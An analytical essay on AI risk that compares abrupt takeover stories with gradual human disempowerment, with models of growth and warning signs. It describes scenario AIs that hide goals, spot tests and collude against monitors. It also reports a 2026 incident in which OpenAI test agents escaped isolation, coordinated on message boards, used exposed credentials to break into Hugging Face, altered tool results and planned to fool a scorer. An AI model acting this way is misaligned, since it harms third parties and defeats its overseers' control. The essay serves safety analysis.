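Drago and Laine disagree with the "Gradual Disempowerment" paper mainly about who gains the power that most people lose. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity as a whole, including the people who own AI, could lose influence. Drago and Laine expect power to pass first to states, companies and rich individuals, and to stay under human control "at least for a while".

The best future they imagine is something like a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone is comfortable but only people with capital can affect the wider world. In a worse one, AI trillionaires rule over a permanent lower class. In the worst, the pursuit of money and power gradually favours AI over people until humanity dies out. They therefore agree with Davidson that a minority will probably end up with power, at least at first, but they think the minority might later lose it.

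Laine's story ends closer to Kulveit and colleagues' view, since even people whose AI systems obey them can't steer the result. The AI companies don't rule either, because Laine expects American politicians to recognise a threat to their own power and to face several competing companies rather than a united industry.

The comparison with oil fits the essay better than the story. Oil can enrich a ruler, as it has Equatorial Guinea's president, but it can't run his government. AI would earn the money and also run the ministries, the companies and the army. Rentier states can therefore show how a small group might stop needing everyone else, but not whether that group would stay in control.

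The case for the second loss depends on competition, which would push owners to leave decisions they no longer understood to AI. That pressure would be strong on a small business and much weaker on a government with few serious rivals. The evidence that most people could lose influence is therefore better than the evidence that everyone could. Who is left in charge also matters, because a human elite could still choose to share its wealth. In Laine's story, China's leaders can still make a promise to their people in 2040, but they might struggle to keep it if doing so left China behind a rival that had promised less.

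## What separates the two kinds of story

The race ending of *AI 2027* and Rudolf Laine's story both reach a time when people live comfortably, do little useful work and leave most decisions to AI. Nearly everyone is dead about a year later in *AI 2027*, while life goes on in Laine's story. The plots are so similar that finding the differences that matter takes some care.

| | Clymer | *AI 2027*, race ending | Kulveit and colleagues | Laine |
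|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Two years | About three years from automated coding to the killing in mid-2030 | Many small steps, with no dates | Fifteen years, to 2040 |
| AI systems that matter | One, in many copies | One American and one Chinese, then a joint successor | A great many, across firms, states and culture | Many competing systems |
| Hidden goals | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No, the systems mostly obey |
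| Human consent | To early use inside the company, then none | To almost every step before the killing, on slanted advice | To each step, though not to the overall result | To each step, under competitive pressure |
| Point of no return | Early 2026, by Clymer's account | Around December 2027 | No identifiable date | No identifiable date |
| Ending | 3% of people survive, as captives | Nearly everyone dies | People lose influence, and perhaps the means to live | People are comfortable but can't steer the combined result |

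The clearest difference is that both abrupt stories need an AI that hides its goals, and neither gradual account does. Consent separates the two kinds less clearly, because even in *AI 2027*, an abrupt story, a committee votes to keep the dangerous system and governments later give it land for its factories. Agent-5 has misled the officials, so their consent means less than it seems to, but nobody has to force them.

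The endings overlap too. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes a concentration of power, in which a few actors hold most of it, from a power shift, in which many actors still hold it but none is human. Misaligned takeover and gradual disempowerment could each lead to either result, or to extinction.

### Where the plots overlap

The two kinds of story are hard to tell apart in their early years. By late 2026 in *AI 2027*, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, people who can manage teams of AIs are earning a great deal, and the stock market has risen 30% in a year. The US Department of Defense has started buying more from OpenBrain, though procurement rules slow the purchases. Junior engineers also struggle in Laine's version of 2026, but the stock market falls.

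In *AI 2027*, obsolete workers live on a generous basic income under captured institutions by 2029. This looks so much like relative disempowerment that someone who read only that chapter could mistake it for the end of a gradual story.

The difference would become visible if people tried to take back their influence. In *AI 2027*, a serious attempt to switch off Consensus-1 would probably bring the attack forward. In Laine's 2040, the systems would comply, and people would then have to live with the consequences of switching off most of their economy. Nobody tries this in either story, so the two worlds can look alike for years.

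### How fast a gradual process can go

Speed seems to separate the two kinds of story better than the plots do, but it depends partly on an assumption about growth. Here is an illustration, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A human economy doubles every 20 years, and a machine economy starts at 1/64 of its size. The machine economy has to double six times more than the human one to catch up, because 2⁶ is 64. If it doubles every T years, it gains 1/T − 1/20 doublings on the human economy each year, so the time to catch up is

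6 / (1/T − 1/20) years.

A machine economy that doubles every year catches up in about 6.3 years, while one that doubles every five years takes 40. The two cases differ only in doubling time, and neither involves a coup or a hidden goal.

The growth rate also affects how long people have to react. Suppose they start to worry when machines make up 10% of the combined economy. Machines would then make up half of it after another 21 years in the slow case, but after 3.3 years in the fast case. The robot economy in *AI 2027* grows faster still, doubling in well under a year.

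This model is very simple. Growth rates would change over time, and the model measures size, which is only loosely related to control. A machine economy that overtook the human one might still belong to people and do what they wanted. But the model does show that "gradual" refers to how people lose influence and implies little about how many years it takes. Benjamin Todd's guess of five to ten years for the whole process is close to the fast case.

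Fast growth also means that a country that holds back falls further behind. If two countries start level and one pauses for a year, it ends up half the size of its rival when machine economies double every year, but only 13% smaller when they double every five years. A government might accept the smaller loss for the sake of caution, but would be much harder to persuade to accept the larger one.

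A slow process can contain sudden events. Europeans took centuries to colonise the Americas, but Hernán Cortés and his local allies brought down the Aztec Empire in about two years. People could similarly lose influence to AI over decades and then lose much more in one crisis.

### The swap test

One way to test how much depends on hidden goals is to keep the adoption path of *AI 2027* but change Agent-5 so that it obeys its operators, tells them the truth and shuts down when they ask. The mass killing and the secret bargain behind the treaty would then disappear from the story. American commanders would also no longer hear exaggerated accounts of Chinese weapons, so they would feel less pressure to hurry.

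The swap would slow adoption somewhat, because deception speeds it up in the original story, but most of the adoption doesn't depend on deception. Firms would still replace workers with something cheaper, and politicians who refused good advice from an AI would still lose to rivals who took it. The slowdown ending is already close to this swap. Its AI is aligned, and America still builds the special economic zones and the robot weapons.

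If AI reliably does what its operators want, what goes wrong depends on who those operators are. In the slowdown ending, the AI obeys a small committee. *Extreme power concentration* also assumes obedient AI and concludes that it could make states more stable and more totalitarian than any before them.

This could happen while elections continue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes a future in which the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting rich, while a small group of oligarchs sets foreign policy, decides what to invest in and shapes what people believe. Nobody has staged a coup, and all of this could happen in the prosperous 2029 that *AI 2027* describes.

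A committee or a group of oligarchs is still human, however, so this doesn't yet show that humanity as a whole would lose control. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes eight ways people could permanently lose any meaningful influence over civilisation. GideonF deliberately makes this harder to show by assuming that researchers know how to build powerful AI systems that shut down on request, don't try to prevent shutdown, and do roughly what their operators want. His mentors on the project included Kulveit and Duvenaud, so the work develops their argument and isn't an independent check on it.

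Several of his routes fit the swapped story well. By 2029, switching off the AI would mean switching off the factories, the hospitals and much of the government, with no human staff left to take over. The off-switch would work, but the damage would be too great for anyone to use it. Organisations that did use it might lose out to those that never did. Leaders might also give up the switch on purpose, because they came to see the AI as a being with rights, or because they feared that a rival would trick them into pressing it at the wrong moment. Legislators could ban arbitrary shutdown on the grounds that the AI has rights, and developers who obeyed the law would then build systems that people can't turn off.

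Other routes reintroduce misalignment. A method that aligns the first powerful systems may fail on later, stronger ones, or may work only most of the time. GideonF also suggests that competition could favour systems that get in the way of their own shutdown, even if they don't intend to, because people turn them off less often. These dangers are real but less relevant to the swap test, because the AI is no longer obedient by the time they matter.

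David Manheim, a commenter on the post, objected that it never says how much control people have today. Even a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably make a company turn off a data centre, let alone quickly. Critics could fairly say this has little to do with AI. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, partly agreed and said he tends to see gradual disempowerment as a continuation of older trends, whereas Duvenaud stresses that things change once people become redundant. The objection matters for the swap test because some of what "still goes wrong" with obedient AI already goes wrong today. The difference with AI is that people would also lose the ability to withhold their work.

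The swap also works in the other direction. If we start with a slow, consensual handover and give a few of the systems hidden goals, they take over an economy and a government that already run without people. In the discussion of the paper's release, a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment" said he finds the subject interesting largely because he thinks the gradual process makes a takeover more likely, much as a race between developers does.

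### Whether alignment removes the gradual danger

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the main objection to the gradual account in the comments as soon as the paper came out. He doubted that this kind of failure is plausible if developers can align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. Paul Christiano had made a similar case in reply to someone else's earlier post.

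Their reasoning is roughly that people don't want terrible things to happen to them. People with an honest and very capable adviser can ask it where events are heading and, if the answer is bad, what to do. The adviser can propose new ways for rivals to make and keep agreements. If people are ruined anyway, their advisers were probably not aligned with them, so the underlying danger was misalignment.

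Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, made a more detailed case in the same thread. He expects the world to keep three features that would make total disempowerment unlikely: AI systems rarely lie outright or tamper with things, they don't get strong legal rights before people have thoroughly aligned them, and there is no major global war. One of the paper's authors replied that he could picture serious disempowerment without any of these failing completely, though he expected the limit on AI rights to fail first.

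Roger was not persuaded. He asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power when companies today mostly serve their owners, and why a politician couldn't win by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods. He wanted a story, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible and power ended up with AIs whose values no human endorsed, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

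This request was fair, but none of the four accounts fully meets it. Even Laine's story omits some of the steps by which obedient AI would leave the most powerful people with nothing.

Tom Davidson develops the objection furthest in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the gradual danger is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned, so that it serves people imperfectly but doesn't seek power. But this state may not last, because gradual disempowerment would take years, and during that time people would have millions of AI researchers working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. If these systems were aligned well enough to make some progress, each generation would help align the next one better. If they sabotaged the work instead, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover rather than gradual disempowerment.

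Davidson then tries to make the strongest case for the argument he is attacking. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, with hundreds of others adapting their models for customers. People come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks, so companies supply them. Some customers still want the truth, but the others take their warnings as an attack. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use AI that delivers a tiny amount of value to its owner and diverts more than 99% of resources to its own worthless projects. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought it unlikely that culture would change so much, especially if older generations no longer died off.

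He also tried the same story with alignment solved. Companies could then make truthful AI but would choose not to, because truthful answers made them look bad, and they would eventually deceive themselves as well as their customers. He had more doubts about this version, because customers can check many of an AI's answers. Companies therefore have to train it to be truthful about those, and it might then be truthful about the answers customers can't check. The staff would also want honest systems for their own use.

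#### AI that serves institutions

In the comments on Davidson's essay, Kulveit replies that calling an AI "aligned" requires saying what it is aligned with. He uses the word for AI that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants reasonably, and he thinks gradual disempowerment would still be a danger with AI aligned in this sense. He expects institutions to own the most important systems and align them with the institutions' own interests.

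If an AI that runs a government serves the state as an organisation, the role of human officials gradually shrinks to approving its decisions. If it serves the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would both resist. Kulveit also thinks Davidson overestimates how much the people at the top control now, because the head of a large organisation often serves it more than they direct it.

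Davidson asked in return why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's instructions. He also didn't see why an AI that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's stated purposes, such as protecting its people. His question about officials is harder for Kulveit to answer, because a president would have the motive and, at first, the authority to intervene. Officials' power to intervene is a weaker defence for everyone else, because a citizen can't rewrite the instructions of the tax authority's AI. Her own AI assistant, if honest, could tell her only that the authority's priorities had changed.

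#### Good advice under competition

The other reply is that competition would remain even if everyone had a loyal adviser. One of Kulveit's co-authors has said he isn't certain of this, and that it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might get better at making threats and binding commitments while the weaker states rejected every compromise for fear of where it would lead.

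Climate change shows that good advice is sometimes not enough. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, and global emissions kept rising for decades. They might have risen faster without the warnings, so the example is better evidence that advice helps too little than that it doesn't help at all.

Much depends on whether rivals compete once or repeatedly. GideonF says the decision to rein in AI may be a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing ahead while the others hold back. Davidson thinks the contest between a few leaders would very likely be repeated, which allows stable cooperation.

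Suppose two countries each get 3 points a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, racing is better whatever the other side does. If the rounds repeat and one betrayal ends the cooperation for good, holding back is at least as good as racing as long as there is at least a 50% chance of another round after each one. These numbers are illustrative, but growth rates affect the result. A country that discovers after a year that its rival has cheated can still respond if it is 13% smaller than the rival, but if it is half the rival's size, there may not be a meaningful second round.

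So Davidson's view is more plausible in a slow world than in a fast one. He also replies that, in a fast world, leaders could wait in a bunker while their AIs competed and collect the proceeds afterwards. That would keep a few dozen people in charge but leave everyone else worse off.

People might also ignore the advice. One participant in the release discussion proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which says that an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't make them wise. If someone wants to keep a comfortable belief, an obedient AI can leave it alone, and the person can still end up ruined. An AI that made people wiser against their wishes could help, but it would be steering them, so they would no longer be fully in control.

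Christiano argues that the damage is limited. Suppose unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on gaining influence over the future, while humans hold 99% and spend only a tenth of theirs that way. The AI ends up with about 9% of the influence, but the loss happens only once. A participant in the thread applied this to people who won't listen to their advisers. If only 1% of people listened, human influence might fall a hundredfold, but that 1% would keep theirs.

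The argument works if the careful minority can keep what they own, but it offers little reassurance to the other 99%. Aligning AI with the people in charge would make it much less likely that everyone loses control, but it would do far less to stop most people from losing influence to whoever the AI serves.

### Whether a future run by AI would be bad

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he writes that it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to an aligned AI that would do better. On this view, the handover could give people more effective control over their circumstances, just as trusting a good surgeon gives a patient control over an illness.

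Another reader of the paper went further and argued that even AIs with goals of their own need not make people worse off. Humans could live on income from land and shares, as retired people do, and rely on the law to protect them from neighbours who could easily overpower them. The reader added that the decline of the aristocracy left most other people better off, and that the interests of AI systems may count too if they can have experiences.

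Critics doubted that the law would hold. Chimpanzees could not have made rules that kept humans out of their forests. People can protect retirees partly because they expect to grow old themselves. AIs would eventually own nearly everything if they also earned better returns on their investments than people did.

Vladimir Nesov suggested a more modest hope in a comment on GideonF's post. Just as a person can be free by running her own affairs without running the world, humanity might govern its own smaller civilisation, with plenty of resources, inside a larger one that belonged mostly to AIs. This would still count as disempowerment under GideonF's definition if humans had no say over the larger civilisation. Whether it would be bad depends on whether humans could defend their own civilisation, which none of these arguments settles.

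### Estimates of the two risks

Few people have published separate estimates for the two paths. Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80% in his interview with Wiblin, recorded in August 2025. He used "doom" to mean the destruction of much of what humanity values. His figure doesn't separate the gradual risk from the rest.

A participant in the release discussion did separate them. He gave about 40% to something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy, and about 20% to AI scheming. He thought precautions would bring the risk of a direct takeover down to about 10%. Davidson seems to say the opposite in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans with alignment solved is a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe.

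The two disagree less than it appears, because the 40% includes futures in which a small human elite ends up in charge, which Davidson counts separately and takes seriously. Both estimates are personal guesses, not based on a model. *New 80k problem profile*, which introduces an article on extreme power concentration, lists the relative importance of deliberate power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse among the things its author wishes people understood better.

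## Warning signs of a seizure, and the incidents of 2026

Getting early notice of an abrupt takeover would require watching a handful of AI companies from the inside. In both abrupt stories, the decisive events happen in one developer's data centres, while the public sees new products, layoffs and a protest, which could equally be part of a gradual story. The useful signs show whether a system is hiding goals and whether people could still find out.

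### What to look for inside a developer

To measure how much of its research AI does by itself, a company could try to estimate how much the work would slow without human researchers. In *AI 2027*, removing all of them in June 2027 would slow OpenBrain's work by half. An honest system could take over this much work too, so automation is poor evidence of bad intentions. It matters because people lose the ability to check what the AI does. OpenBrain's staff need several days to verify a day of Agent-3's work, and by September they can barely follow the research.

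Deception during training is better evidence about goals, but that evidence becomes ambiguous once the deception stops. Agent-3 covers up its failures and at first fabricates data. Honesty training makes this rarer, but OpenBrain can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. The company also stages chances to misbehave, for example by telling Agent-3 that the employee who monitors it is on sick leave. Agent-4 later recognises such tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work. In Clymer's story, OpenEye stages fake rebellions to see whether the copies of U3 that act as monitors will report them. The real rebels mention obscure facts that no human would have thought to put in a test, so the monitors know the rebellion is real and don't report it.

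The value of these tests depends on whether people can read the system's reasoning, because reading it gives them some chance of tracing a strange result to its cause. An observer should therefore note when a company can no longer read that reasoning, and whether it trains the written reasoning to look good.

The warning sign outsiders are most likely to notice is an AI acting without authorisation on another organisation's computers, because the victim can report it. In Clymer's story, newspapers report a few months before the war that an AI agent was caught hacking a rival AI company, which worries people but changes nothing. Safety tests can show earlier that an AI is able to do such things. In AI 2027, OpenBrain finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself onto outside servers and evade detection, though the tests can't show whether it would try.

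The last thing to watch is how the company's leaders treat bad news. At OpenBrain, anyone who objects bears the burden of proof. Staff patch each problem without knowing whether they have fixed its cause, and after the Oversight Committee votes to keep Agent-4, the company ignores new warnings as it ignored earlier memos. A company that can't say in advance what evidence would make it stop will probably find a reason to carry on.

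Outsiders can't see most of this. OpenBrain has agreed to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the institute doesn't learn about the best ones.

### Why quiet months prove little

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's leading system is misaligned. A month then passes without any incident. If a misaligned system would stay quiet for a month with probability 0.5, and an aligned one with probability 0.9, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of

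(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.82,

or about 12%. Three quiet months in a row would bring it down to about 4%. An incident in the first month would have raised it to about 56%.

Now suppose a misaligned system can hide, so it also stays quiet with probability 0.9. The estimate then remains 20%, even after a hundred quiet months.

In practice the observer wouldn't know which case applied. Suppose the 20% is split evenly between misaligned systems that can hide and ones that can't. Quiet months gradually rule out the ones that can't, but the odds between a misaligned system that can hide and an aligned one stay at 10 to 80, so the estimate levels off at about 11%. To lower it further, the observer needs evidence that a misaligned system would struggle to fake, such as reasoning that people can read or the contradictory answers that expose Agent-4 in the slowdown ending.

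An absence of warning signs after a fix is especially hard to interpret, because an aligned system and a newly cautious one would look the same. When OpenBrain retrains Agent-4, the warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 carries on as before, only more carefully.

All these numbers are invented. Barnett and colleagues object to suspicions that no good behaviour can dispel, and their objection could apply to the second case. If silence can't lower the 20%, that figure needs a justification other than silence.

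A company with poor monitoring will see few warning signs even from a misaligned system that makes no effort to hide, as happened in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication.

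The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The test's designers accidentally made an estimated 30–40% of the tasks impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a public version.

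The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in training couldn't reach a file it needed and left a note in a shared store of software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the store and began leaving their own notes. On 13 May, an agent used someone's exposed Hugging Face login to look for the same file. By 26 May, agents had used the store to get onto the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some of this.

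On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and said there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI wiped the store, closed the holes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within a day, the new agents had improvised another message board.

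About 1,200 agents used the new boards over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent with an unusually large budget issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It had taken over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task. Agents developed conventions for vetoing one another's plans, and some began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them.

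On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. The next morning it found a way to make the company's servers return private data. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed, including more than 90% of those already established on the board. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

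Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, so it can't say how far they would have got. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on the 13th and announced the break-in on the 16th. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It realised that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, while investigating an alert about something else they were doing.

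### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They didn't submit these flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, and according to METR, the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had. Instead they broke into another company, mainly to look for clues about how to fool the check they expected.

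METR bases this on what the agents wrote as they joined. Of 100 that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and about 60 joined mainly because of it. Around 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Two-thirds also showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, which is closer to how AIs accumulate resources in the takeover stories. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

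Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One noted this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because it would be social engineering, although the same agent appears to have found the exposed credentials. No agent tried to alert a human. METR found between three and six that considered it, and one of those decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task.

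About 7% of the transcripts also contain tool results that agents had altered, all of them apparently small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, though the behavior looks like scheming. Agents often discussed getting past automated security checks and only rarely discussed hiding from people. In the clearest exceptions, agents targeted Hugging Face and gave malicious uploads bland, misleading descriptions.

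There are reasons to be cautious about these findings. The transcripts were so long that METR had to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so METR's picture of their motives may be too charitable. METR also could not rule out that Sol was being deceptive. The investigators could not question the research model, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

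On the other hand, these investigators were unlikely to overlook scheming for lack of interest. Greenblatt is one of the people Clymer thanks for conversations that inspired his story. They looked for plots against humans and found little, which is some evidence that such plots were rare.

### How closely the attack fits the takeover stories

The setting of the Hugging Face breach fits *AI 2027* well. An internal model that the public never used did most of the damage, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best models from the British institute through a similar gap.

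The most striking resemblance to the stories is in how the copies cooperated. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One with a large budget left hesitated, but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself. Agent-4's copies behave somewhat similarly when they accept being switched off while the collective protects itself. Clymer's plot also depends on U3's copies staying loyal to one another, and the July attack makes that easier to believe. METR saw no agents free-riding on the others' work, even though two different models were involved. But these agents had been apart for days at most, and nearly all of them wanted the same thing, whereas U3's copies spend months in rival countries. OpenAI had also trained the research model to collaborate, so it may have cooperated because of that training and not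 out of concern for a group's survival.

Both stories' account of how bad goals begin also has some support. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The research model went through training while the earlier message board and the unauthorised internet access were available. So training can strengthen rule-breaking in real systems, as it does in U3 before OpenEye trains the cheating away. In the stories, a desire for high scores then grows into a desire for power, but the July attack provides no good evidence of that step.

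In other respects, the agents were unlike U3 or Agent-5. They crashed a server, set off alarms, misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, and wrote down their intentions in words that investigators could read. A patient schemer would have done none of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, which seems right. The attack therefore shows misalignment and a good deal of persistence and teamwork, but very little scheming against the people in charge. We can't tell from it whether a quieter system somewhere is hiding better.

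METR could tell attempts to fool a scorer from attempts to fool people largely because it could read the agents' written reasoning. From the agents' actions alone, investigators might have mistaken the faked records for a plot against OpenAI's staff, or missed a real plot. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on this reasoning. That makes its models less likely to learn to write what an overseer would like to read.

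The response inside the company only partly fits the stories. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. On-call staff judged an alert minor, and in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. In the story, by contrast, OpenBrain's leaders read the safety team's memo and decide to take the risk. OpenAI's failure is more ordinary and probably easier to correct, but it is discouraging that it allowed hundreds of agents to attack without any of them having to deceive management.

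Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted quite differently from OpenBrain. By 23 July it had shut down the work it knew was using the research model's family, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model itself.

Even so, removing a system doesn't always remove the access it has gained. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared store, and used them to regain administrator control. Unlike the later versions of U3, which inherit its memories, these agents seem merely to have come across the keys and code, but finding them still gave the agents an advantage.

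## Warning signs of gradual disempowerment, and the adoption figures so far

Investigators could reconstruct the July attack because the agents left transcripts and broke into a company that noticed. A gradual loss of influence would involve no break-in and perhaps no victim to report it. People would have to detect it in slow-moving statistics, many of which they don't yet collect. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, write that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking how human decision-making erodes.

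### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for the economy, culture and the state. The table lists the main ones alongside the closest data available in 2026.

| Proposed measure | Nearest available data | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | Wages and profits in national accounts | Which part of the profits comes from AI's work |
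| Fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI | Surveys of whether firms and executives use AI | Who prevails when an executive and the AI disagree |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Surveys of whether firms use AI agents | How much an agent may spend without approval |
| AI's share of widely consumed content | Estimates of how many new web articles AI wrote | How many people read them |
| Relationships between people and AI | Surveys, and studies of chatbot conversations | What happens in people's lives afterwards |
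| Complexity of legislation | Counts of words and cross-references | Whether AI had anything to do with it |
| AI's role in law, policy and security | Lists of AI uses that some governments publish | How often officials overrule the AI, and most military uses |

Some of these would be hard to measure even with full access to the data. If a lawyer charges £1,000 for a contract that an AI mostly drafted, a statistician has no obvious way to decide how much of the fee belongs in AI's share of GDP. For content, the marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles on the web. But it found that people had written most of the articles in Google's search results, so AI's share of what people read may be much smaller.

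A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, is meant to bring indicators like these together. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a combined measure of power, but the measure compares groups with a stake in AI and would not directly show people losing power to AI systems.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest a more general method, which could apply to a company board or a parliament. They look for decisive coalitions, meaning groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. In a five-member investment committee that decides by majority, any three members can settle a decision, so there are ten possible groups of three that can do so. If AI systems take two of the seats, people still hold 60% of them, but only one of the ten groups consists entirely of people. If AI systems take a third seat, they can settle any decision without a human vote, while the two remaining people need at least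 one AI's vote.

The committee could also keep five human members but lose influence because an AI chose which investments they saw. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. It is probably closer to how managers use AI today than giving an AI a seat on the board, and it can't be detected by counting committee members.

### Why the signs are hard to read

Governments could think they were doing well while people lost influence, because most of the statistics they watch could improve. Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to bring strong growth, and perhaps less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

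Nobody knows what level of any measure should cause alarm. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question. A country might lose its democracy while workers still earn half of national income, or keep it after their share falls to a fifth. Without a threshold, people can always wait for another year of data, because each year's figure looks much like the last.

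The institutions that would have to respond are changing too. A parliament that relies on AI to summarise evidence might learn about AI's influence mainly from those summaries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that losses of human control may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded their authority. It suggests longitudinal studies, which follow the same institutions over time, but adds that researchers first need to define clearly what they are looking for.

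Adoption figures also fail to separate helpful uses from harmful ones. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online forum post, gives the example of people who use AI to write all their code. They may have lost nothing important, and many would call this progress.

### How many firms use AI

The best American figures come from the Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of firms every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses this survey and finds that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure rises to 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, it was 50–60%. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer.

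The share has grown slowly since. It was between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reports that an official working paper put it at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026.

The Census Bureau changed its AI question in November 2025, so comparisons with earlier figures need care. It stopped asking firms about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). About 9% of firms reported using AI in mid-2025 under the old question. If the two series are joined, AI use appears to double in a few months, but some of the increase came from the new wording.

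Even the old series was reported as both rising and falling. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the adoption rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. That autumn, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that the employment-weighted share had recently fallen by a percentage point to 11%. Both could be right, since Allen's figure covers a year and Mint's covers a short period at the end of it, and they weight firms differently.

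Adoption figures also depend on whom researchers ask. Allen cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% of companies reported using AI. *High hopes*, a newsletter article about the survey, adds that average use was only an hour and a half a week. It seems very unlikely that AI was making most major decisions at these companies, although it may have shaped the documents executives read.

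AI may be getting closer to decisions in small businesses. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners. The share of AI users who applied it to financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that only 18% used agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own. This is the closest figure to a measure of unsupervised spending, but it is a poor one because an owner may approve every payment an agent makes. People who sign up for a business course are also unlikely to be typical small-business owners.

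### Jobs and the labour share

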